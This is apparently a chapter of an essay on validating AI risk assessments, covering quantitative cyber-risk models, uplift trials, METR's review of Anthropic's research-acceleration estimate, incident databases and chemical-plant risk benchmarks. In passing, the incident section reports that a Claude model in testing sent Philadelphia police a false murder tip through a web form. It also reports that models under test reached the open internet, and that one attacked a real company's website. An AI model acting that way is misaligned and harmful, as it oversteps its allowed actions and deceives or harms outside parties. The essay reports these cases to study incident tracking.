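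The wording of these frameworks still matters because governments have begun to rely on it. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company promises only to "consider" a pause, the state has very little to enforce.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code asks them to model serious risks and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, but it accepts estimates in words or on a matrix as well as in numbers. A company can therefore meet this part of the code by rating a harm "unlikely, severe", and a regulator will have trouble showing later that the estimate was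 wrong.

### Building a risk model

A risk model fills in the steps between the test and the harm. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for building such models. The team used this method to build the nine cyberattack models in SaferAI's companion paper on cybersecurity.

For each scenario, the modellers choose an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's spies stealing secrets. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company through its public website or another exposed program, steals its files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The team left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. This saves effort, but it makes the share of scenarios in which AI helps attackers a poor guide to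 cyberattacks in general.

For each scenario, the team estimates a baseline risk without AI from four quantities: how many groups attempt this kind of attack, how many attempts each group makes per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year in dollars. The team chose dollars so it could compare scenarios, but the worst harm from an attack on a water plant may not be financial.

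To estimate the chance of success, the team breaks the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting in, moving around the network and removing data. The attacker has to succeed at every step the team includes. With five steps and a 40% chance at each, given success at the one before, the chance of completing the attack is about 1% (0.4⁵). If the true figure for each step is 50%, the chance of completing the attack is about 3%.

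The baseline figures come from crime statistics, security companies, case studies and expert review. They are weak because criminals don't publish their failures, victims often don't disclose attacks, and sources give widely different values for the same quantity.

The team next asked how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. It considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for marking. It chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix 40 real software flaws. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimates depend on how well models solve hacking problems, which is a poor guide to whether they can write a convincing phishing email.

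**Expert estimates.** No benchmark includes a method for converting its scores into estimates of crime, so the team asked experts for those estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which reports an earlier and simpler version of this exercise, defends the approach by arguing that many AI risks have no precedent. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates for the risks of power plants.

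For the small-company ransomware scenario, the team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again. This method, a modified Delphi process, collects expert judgements in rounds so that people can learn from one another without having to agree.

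Doing the same for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary experts. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team turns each estimate and its range into a probability distribution, then combines the distributions with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible annual damage rather than a single figure.

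Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) proposed a coarser method, which Murray and colleagues compare with their own. It multiplies three probabilities: that a model has a capability, that someone will misuse the capability if the model has it, and that the misuse will lead to harm. Assessors place the result in a band that spans an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and combine it with a severity level in a matrix. For example, invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.005 give 0.00045, which falls in that band. If the third probability should have been 0.02, the result moves up a band. Using bands makes people less likely to mistake the estimate for a precise one, but the three probabilities are still just as hard to determine.

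### How uncertainty multiplies

The next example uses the four factors from the cyberattack models, with invented figures for one type of ransomware.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI, best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$30 million** |

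AI appears to triple the damage. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each figure in the right-hand column is within a factor of two of the truth. The number of groups, for example, is probably between 60 and 240. That precision seems reasonable for something as hard to observe as crime.

If all four figures are half their true values, the actual damage is 16 times the best guess (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), or $480 million. If all four are twice their true values, it is about $1.9 million.

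Errors may partly cancel, with one figure too high and another too low. If the four errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is a factor of four either way, from $7.5 million to $120 million. But the errors may have a common cause. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on all four factors, and then the range widens to between $1.9 million and $480 million.

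The average damage also changes. Damage can be hundreds of millions of dollars above the best guess but at most $30 million below it, so the average is higher than the best guess. It is about $43 million if the errors are independent and $124 million if they move together. If a regulator set a limit of $50 million a year on average damage, the same four best guesses and ranges would meet it if the errors were assumed to be independent, but exceed it if they were assumed to move together.

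In each round of the simulation, Murray and colleagues draw the values for all the factors from the same expert's estimates, which preserves any tendency of that expert to guess high or low. This method can't correct for a mistake that all nine experts share.

### What the nine models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without it. Models that could solve every benchmark task raised the expected damage further. AI has improved a lot since then, so the estimates for the stronger models are probably more relevant now.

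For small-company ransomware, the experts' and the language model's estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these three numbers are multiplied together, the total would fall by a factor of about 37 if all of them were 70% lower (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). The other eight scenarios relied on the language model alone, so their estimates may be too low, as the team acknowledges.

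The human experts' estimates also had problems. The correlation between an expert's disagreement with the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, although experts would normally be expected to give wider ranges when they disagree. One expert estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline, perhaps having overlooked the baseline figure. Another gave identical answers for five tasks of increasing difficulty.

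Some of the results are partly side effects of the method. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. For quantities, the team calculates the average as:

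average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose a baseline has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 150. The average is 40. If the language model keeps 20 as the most likely value but gives a range of 15 to 25, the average falls to 20, which halves the estimated risk.

The largest increase from current AI was in amateur phishing, the scenario that the two benchmarks suit least. The increase may well be real, since language models write good emails, but the benchmark scores are not good evidence for it.

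The risk models also assume that every attacker in the scenario uses AI and that attackers have full access to its dangerous abilities. Both assumptions would overstate the harm in practice. The second makes sense for finding out what an AI model could help attackers do, but it means the results don't show how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk. This was also one of the team's main complaints about capability thresholds. Measuring that reduction would require running the risk models again with estimates of how often the safeguards fail.

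In the methodology paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe their method as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. Building nine models is good evidence that a team can carry out the method, but it doesn't establish that the dollar figures are right. They acknowledge that this is because there is little data on harm that anyone can trace directly to AI.

### Measuring the help directly

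An uplift study replaces some of this guesswork with an experiment. Researchers randomly split people into two groups and give both the same task, but only one group can use an AI model. If the real task is dangerous, they use a harmless stand-in. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much the AI helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks similar to the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use language models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without.

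The models had done very well on written biology tests, so anyone relying on those scores would probably have expected a bigger benefit. But only a handful of people in either group finished, so the trial can't rule out a useful amount of help. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For all the tasks combined, AI raised the success rate by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

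People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks on their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it. The tools have changed a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about relying on staff surveys to measure how much AI helps.

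Even a precise uplift study provides only one part of a risk model. If AI doubles the share of students who can complete a laboratory task, someone still has to estimate how many people want to cause an epidemic and what else would stop them. Murray and colleagues cite Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who start from hypothetical trial results and estimate how much more likely each would make an attack. One such result is a 10-point rise in the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. These estimates can show in advance which trial results should change a decision, but they are still expert judgement.

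### An outside check on Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic has to make a similar judgement about how much AI speeds up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning twice.

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May. In an updated version of that review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found the report's evidence inadequate. One reason was that Anthropic had used a staff survey, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to the kind of questions it asked. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating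 all of it.

Anthropic changed its threshold before the August report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the new rule. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

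In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's reading of the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

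In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Most of the team judged that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. An index combining many benchmarks gave 1.9, but changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A range that wide makes a single threshold of two of little use, and a statement that progress is "below the threshold" can be accurate and still mislead readers.

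Staff surveys don't help much with the conversion either. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra argues that this is compatible with progress only twice as fast, because better software is one of several sources of progress, and researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, accelerating software improvements 2.5-fold requires researchers to work about six times faster (2.5 squared). If labour has a weight of 70%, they need to be only 3.7 times faster. Cotra also expects the required speed-up to grow as the easy ideas run out, and puts it at perhaps tenfold now. The poll and METR's estimate could therefore both be right, but converting one into the other requires choosing those weights.

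Anthropic accepts much of METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. Early in November, the company told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

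METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the reasoning. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, and McCandlish acknowledged that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and removing the details may even be good for safety, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

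The terms of outside review vary between projects. For the acceleration study, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered to the conclusions. For an October review of another section of the same report, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review. The reviewers had only the company's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not the underlying data.

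The check on the August report worked because METR could compare the public and private versions and look at the data behind them. It gave readers a more informative description of the speed-up, but research speed is still several steps away from harm. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but this was agreement between two sets of experts, so it has the same limits as the agreement between assessors in the previous section.

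### When a rough estimate is good enough

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They published the figures because experts who see a specific number can say which part of it they dispute. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may not discover that one expects damage to double and the other expects it to rise twentyfold. A model also shows where more research would help most. If experts agree on the chance of success but differ tenfold on the number of attackers, another hacking benchmark is unlikely to narrow the risk estimate much.

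How useful a rough estimate is depends on the decision. In the ransomware example, a limit of $50 million was of little use because the plausible range ran from well below it to far above it. By contrast, a safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and prevents a tenth of the damage would be worth having almost whatever the true figure is. Even at $1.9 million, the bottom of the wider range, it would prevent about $190,000 of damage. The team can act without narrowing the range first, although it should check that the safeguard does prevent a tenth of the damage.

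A developer that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to release the model, and its choice of safeguards implies some view of that risk. Writing the view down as a number lets other people argue with it. But a director who sees "$30 million" on a slide without the range may treat it as a measurement, which is less likely with the word "moderate".

Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong, as Murray and colleagues argue. If a model predicts ten times more damage and the yearly figures barely move, the modellers have to explain why. This works best when the predicted change is large. Ransom payments can swing widely from one year to the next, so the totals might not show whether a predicted rise of 30% was right.

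## Checking predictions against recorded harm

To show that a risk estimate was wrong, someone has to count the harm that followed. None of the framework studies described so far did this, so they did not test predictive validity. A fair test needs records that few organisations keep, and some harms are so rare that even good records would provide little evidence. Engineers in older industries have faced the same difficulties for decades, and some have published the results of checking their own methods.

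### What a fair test needs

The assessors have to start with a dated prediction that could turn out to be false. "Medium risk of bias" doesn't qualify, because an assessor can call almost any outcome medium afterwards. The retailer's prediction that a career gap will keep 45 people from getting a recruiter's attention in the first year after launch is better. A range would be better still, since the exact figure will almost certainly be wrong.

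Anyone checking a prediction also has to define the harm before seeing any results, including whether an applicant counts as harmed if a recruiter would have read her CV and turned her down anyway. They need to know how many times the system was used, because ten wrongful refusals among 200 applications is a much worse record than ten among 20,000. Someone also has to follow up the people who never complain, for long enough that slow harms can appear.

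The retailer already has most of this. Its system refuses about 16,000 of the 20,000 applications it receives each year, and recruiters reread 200 random refusals a month. If the prediction of 45 wrongful refusals a year is right, a month's sample will contain about 0.5 on average, so the team can learn very little from it. A year's sample of 2,400 should contain about seven, or about 22 if the true figure is 150. After a year the retailer could tell 45 from 150, provided its recruiters can recognise a wrongful refusal.

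Checking a whole framework requires many systems and involves two separate questions. The first is whether systems rated high cause more harm than systems rated low. The second is whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the harms assessors gave a 10% chance actually happen. A framework could rank systems perfectly even if every probability were ten times too high. It would still help a director decide which system to fix first, but not whether a system's risk falls within a fixed limit.

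Suppose serious incidents happen each year in 2% of the systems rated high-risk and 1% of those rated low-risk. A researcher would have to follow about 2,300 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hardly any organisation has that many, so several would have to pool their records and agree on what a serious incident is.

### When the harm is rare

Suppose a system has run *n* times without causing a particular harm. Its true rate of harm may still be above zero, and the question is how high the rate could be before a clean record would become surprising. If each use has the same probability *p* of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

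p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once in 10,000 uses, an organisation needs about 30,000 uses without it. If the harm happens once, the number rises to about 47,000, and if it happens twice, to about 63,000. Testing the same way whether an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion flight-hours without one.

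The rule helps prevent overconfidence when early results look good. If the retailer's recruiters find no wrongful refusals in their first 200 CVs, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or about 240 people a year, more than five times the predicted figure.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for software. For example, a faulty update might refuse every applicant for a month. A year of normal operation gives the retailer 20,000 harmless applications, but they provide little evidence about this hazard, because all the applications that pass through one version share its faults. The relevant sample is the updates, and after 12 harmless ones, the upper bound on the chance that the next one goes wrong is 22%.

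Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, describe this problem in quantitative risk assessment (QRA), the practice of calculating how often an industrial system will cause accidents. They point out that if a QRA predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident is negligible evidence that the prediction was correct. The chance of forty years without an accident is 99.996% if the prediction is right, and still 96% if the system is a thousand times more dangerous than predicted.

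### When the warning works

When an assessment leads to a good fix, the harm it predicted doesn't occur, so after enough fixes a useful rating can look worthless. In the following example of 100 invented systems, assessors gave high ratings to most of the dangerous ones, ten in all, and their organisations then fixed nine of those ten.

| Rating | Systems | Would cause serious harm if nobody acted | Cause serious harm after the fixes |
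|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 (50%) | 1 (5%) |
| Low | 80 | 4 (5%) | 4 (5%) |

Systems with a high rating were ten times as likely to cause serious harm as systems with a low rating before the fixes, and equally likely afterwards. A researcher who had only the figures from after the fixes would advise everyone to stop using the framework, and serious harm would increase if they did.

This problem is smaller for ratings of the risk that remains after mitigation, and some AI systems also allow a more direct check. The retailer could keep a copy of the original design, run it on each new application without acting on its scores, and count how many people with career gaps it would have refused. That would test the team's original prediction of 180 people a year without refusing anyone. A nuclear operator can't run an unsafe version of a reactor alongside the safe one. The method only works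 for harms that are visible in the output, so it wouldn't show how recruiters would have behaved if they had seen the old scores.

### When the system changes

At 20,000 applications a year, the retailer would need 18 months to reach 30,000, and few companies go that long without changing their software. If it updates the system every month and treats each version as a new system, each version handles about 1,700 applications. A clean record for one version shows only that its rate of harm is below about 1 in 560.

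The team can combine its counts from different versions if it has reason to think that an update did not change the relevant behaviour. It could rerun its 1,000 pairs of CVs on each new version and restart the count only when the result changes. This is harder for the most capable general-purpose models, because an update can change abilities that nobody thought to test.

Oil and gas engineers have worked for some time on assessing the risk of systems that change. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) explains that their design-stage risk assessments take little account of later changes in how people run an installation. In dynamic risk analysis, operators address this by collecting indicators of how well the safety equipment is working and using them to update the risk estimate. One method multiplies a baseline leak frequency by a factor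 for the condition of the equipment and another for the quality of management. If the baseline is one leak in 1,000 years, and the factors are 2 for worn equipment and 1.5 for poor management, the updated estimate is three leaks in 1,000 years.

The equipment factor in that method can only make the estimate worse, because metal wears out. An AI system doesn't wear out gradually, and a single update can suddenly make it much better or worse, so an AI version of the method would need different indicators. It would also need its own validation. The 2019 paper says engineers have paid limited attention to whether dynamic risk analysis is valid in practice.

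### What incident databases can count

If organisations don't publish their own follow-up, researchers can turn to public incident databases. Two of the best-known are the AI Incident Database, where people submit news reports and editors check and group them, and the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, which uses software to find incidents in the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases contain only what somebody made public or chose to submit.

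News reports are a poor basis for estimating how often AI incidents happen. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. The number of reports on an incident is also a poor measure of how much attention it got, because one prolific contributor often submits many of them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that people classify incidents and harms differently, and that three of the incidents it cites may not count as AI incidents under some definitions.

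The same paper found 39 incidents involving Tesla's AI systems in the database and 36 involving Facebook's, each about 6% of the total. Readers can't use these counts to judge whose AI is more dangerous, or whether either company's AI is dangerous for the amount it is used. That would require the miles driven and the posts shown, which newspapers don't report with the incidents. Both companies are also famous, which makes their failures more newsworthy.

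The collections can also overcount. Jiao and colleagues drew their incidents involving children from these two collections and a third. They warn that one product can generate many incidents and that the collections may list related events separately. But slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report, and none of the accounts in the study came from a child.

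*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The biases multiply across the filters. If a dramatic kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases will end up in the database. If a quiet kind has a 50% chance each time, 1.6% will. If the two kinds are equally common, the database will contain 34 dramatic cases for every quiet one.

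A recent case shows how long the first filters can take. On 18 July 2026, in an automated test by Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and said it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

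| Filter | The false tip in Philadelphia | A carer whom the retailer wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Police were unaware until October | She sees an ordinary refusal |
| Attribution | Police had the tip but no apparent reason to link it to an AI model | She probably blames the competition |
| Record | The website kept it | The retailer keeps her score until it deletes the file |
| Disclosure | Anthropic told the police, then the public | The retailer has no reason to tell anyone |
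| Capture | News agencies covered it worldwide | There is no report to find |
| Definition | Debatable, since the spam filter stopped the tip | Fits easily |

A researcher who checked on this test at the end of September would have recorded no incidents. The example also shows that a hazard list can leave out something as ordinary as submitting a form on someone else's website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal details or send anything harmful, but that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

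A developer's own logs can supply the number of uses that press reports lack. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched that many transcripts for cases in which a model under test had reached the open internet, and found four models that had. Most of the transcripts presumably came from sessions in which this failure could not have happened, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate. The cases also weren't independent, because all of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and one model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Depending on the purpose, the right count could be four models, a larger number of runs, or one partner.

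*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to estimate incident rates by comparing an index of incidents with an index of AI use, and reports that incidents have declined relative to use. The biases it lists make this decline hard to interpret. Growing public interest in AI increases reporting, while failures that have become routine stop making the news. The number of cases a company discloses depends on how much it spends on finding them, and the number of lawsuits depends partly on lawyers' activity. The paper argues that some of its sources overcount incidents, for instance because of duplicate complaints, so the true decline must be steeper. This follows only if the overcounting grew during the period, because a constant share of duplicates would leave the trend unchanged. Growing underreporting would produce a measured decline even if the true rate had not changed.

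*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) is perhaps the nearest thing to a comparison of predictions with outcomes. It matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US securities regulator, and sorted the incidents into "covered" and "missed". An incident counts as covered if the company disclosed that type of risk, however vaguely, so a stricter comparison of the wording would count fewer. The sample leaves out companies that don't file with the regulator, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. A missed incident isn't necessarily a bad forecast, because companies write these filings about risks to themselves, and the incident may not have harmed the company. The study shows which kinds of risk companies mention, but it can't test whether they judged the likelihood correctly.

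Compulsory reporting would remove some of the filters that determine which harms get recorded. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the most serious risks to report serious incidents, and a draft of its code of practice asked signatories for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. Those details should improve knowledge of how harms happen. To calculate incident rates from the reports, the regulator would also need to know how much people use each model.

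### How older industries checked their methods

The 2019 paper on oil and gas takes its validation methods from Suokas, a Finnish researcher who studied the validity of safety analysis in the 1980s. The first is a reality check, in which analysts compare an assessment with accidents at similar installations. The second is a benchmark, in which they compare it with a parallel analysis of the same installation. The third is peer review by technical experts.

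Past accidents can show a hazard that the analysts left out, but they can't confirm the probability of an accident that has never happened. Two parallel analyses can agree and both be wrong, especially if they use the same data. The 2019 paper's benchmark compares two methods that both add up weighted indicators, so it would not reveal a mistake common to that approach. Peer reviewers may have learned the same habits as the people they review.

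Several industries use quantitative risk analysis to design, license and run dangerous installations. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviewed the research on whether such analysis is valid and found comparatively little of it. The review also treated the effectiveness of the validation methods as a question that needed evidence.

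No single industry stands out as the example to copy, either. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 papers published in the journal *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. It found no relationship between how often authors tried to validate their models and the industry, country or type of model. With so many categories, a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate difference, but it would probably have shown a large one.

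Rae and colleagues went looking for evidence on three claims that people make for QRA, from the most ambitious to the least.

| Claim | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| The total risk figure is accurate enough to base decisions on | False |
| QRA improves safety more than similar work without numbers | Plausible, but nobody has tested it |
| QRA is of some use | Plausible, but too weak to justify the expense |

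Rae and colleagues found very little evidence of any kind on quantitative risk assessment (QRA), and its critics had no more data than its defenders. One author had claimed that fault trees, a standard way of calculating how component failures combine into an accident, underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude". Rae and colleagues traced the claim back to a hypothetical remark.

The case against the accuracy of risk assessments is indirect, because nobody is going to run the ideal experiment, in which many teams would build the same plant, operate every copy for perhaps 30 years and count the accidents. But if different teams get very different answers for the same plant, most of those answers must be wrong. Reliability studies can therefore refute a claim of accuracy, even though they can't confirm one.

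### The same plant, several teams

European researchers have run three such exercises on chemical plants. The first covered an ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, its aims were to compare methods and data and to find out how large the uncertainties were and where they came from.

The second, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001, and *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the results. Seven experienced teams, including the British safety regulator and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, analysed another ammonia store, and two large research centres coordinated the work. The teams all received the same documents, could visit the site and question the staff, and agreed on some common assumptions.

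| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the connection to an ammonia truck break or come loose? | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 |
| How often will a pressurised tank burst? | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 77,000 years | 33 |
| How far from a burst pressurised tank could the gas kill someone? | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| How far out is a resident's yearly risk of death from the plant above 1 in 100,000? | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |

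A ratio of 14,000 means that at least one team was wrong by a factor of more than 100, whatever the true frequency is. The answers in the third row would lead a planner to keep homes either 570 metres or almost four kilometres away, depending on which team the planner relied on. Rae and colleagues report that differences of more than a thousandfold were common across the benchmark exercises, and that the largest were around a millionfold.

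Much of the disagreement came from ordinary decisions that the final figure doesn't show. For a leak from one pipeline, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another counted 1,000. Only some teams included valves, and some took different failure rates from the same source. These choices resemble the retailer's decision to leave its advertising out of the assessment, and they suggest that two AI teams could reach very different results without either making a mistake in the analysis.

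The teams also meant different things by phrases such as "likely event". In an earlier exercise, the error ranges each team put around its own figures were much narrower than the spread between teams, so the teams were too confident.

Other results were more encouraging. The teams' lists of scenarios differed in many details, but all seven identified the most important hazards, though there could be others that all seven missed. The six teams that calculated probabilities broadly agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, even though their figures differed hugely. The seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident, but not how likely each was, and got quite a different order.

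All six teams would also have declared the plant unacceptable. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the Dutch-style limit used in the exercise allows about 10 people to be affected, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. Their agreement is less impressive because the organisers had invented a much denser population around the plant than any real plant would have, partly to bring out the differences between estimates. Still, a hundredfold error need not change the decision if the risk is far enough from the limit.

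The third exercise, reported in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007), applied the method to reviewers. Safety authorities from Central and Eastern Europe each reviewed the same existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. They all used the same software, so the organisers could see how differences between reviews changed the estimated risk to the surrounding area. AI risk assessment would benefit from a similar exercise. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning are useful, but nobody knows whether a second team with the same access would have agreed with them.

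### Whether AI faces a harder test

Defenders of AI risk frameworks could fairly object that no industry has shown that its risk assessments predict its worst accidents. Aven (2012) finds in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on quantitative risk assessment (QRA), that such assessments generally do not meet the scientific criteria of reliability and validity, although they can under certain conditions. Rae and colleagues believe that QRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Anyone who rejects an AI framework because nobody has shown that it predicts catastrophes would also have to reject much of nuclear and chemical safety.

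I don't think the objection carries very far, though, for AI systems whose harms are common.

The retailer expects dozens of wrongful refusals a year, so it could check its prediction within twelve months, whereas a reactor operator who expects one accident in a million years could not. AI systems also produce logs, and developers can rerun the systems on the same inputs as often as they like. It is therefore reasonable to expect more evidence from AI assessors about frequent harms than engineers could give about a meltdown.

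Older industries test some of the numbers behind their risk estimates for rare and catastrophic harms, which AI assessors mostly don't do. They collect failure records for pumps, valves and other parts, and Rae and colleagues point to work by the US nuclear regulator and NASA that compared estimates for such frequent events with what happened. These comparisons can't validate the overall risk estimate. AI assessors could similarly check the individual steps of a risk model, such as how often a misuse filter fails, against the developer's logs.

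Engineers have also measured how much their experts disagree. The differences were large, but engineers now know to trust a ranking of accidents more than the estimated frequencies behind it, and to check closely how each team set the boundaries of its analysis. The AI studies of agreement covered only individual threats, controls and outputs, so nobody can give similar advice about a finished assessment of an AI system.

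Rae and colleagues propose a minimum standard that doesn't require waiting for accidents. They sort risk assessments into levels according to their flaws, and an assessment stays at the lowest level if its record is too incomplete for someone else to reconstruct the work. Another flaw at that level is relying on source material that readers can't obtain. Anyone outside Anthropic and METR who reads the redacted assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research has this problem. At the next level, the flaws include assuming that a system is safe because it behaves as designed. A team that saw nothing wrong with the retailer's original scoring model because the model faithfully copied past recruiters would have made that mistake.

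## Why frameworks are built for one sector and what carries over to others

The seven teams that assessed the ammonia store disagreed about almost every number, but they were all estimating how often the same tanks would burst and how far the gas would spread. A questionnaire meant for any AI system in any organisation can't be that specific. One question might be whether the system could treat people unfairly. A bank, a hospital and a school can all answer that, but it would be hard to show that any of their answers was wrong.

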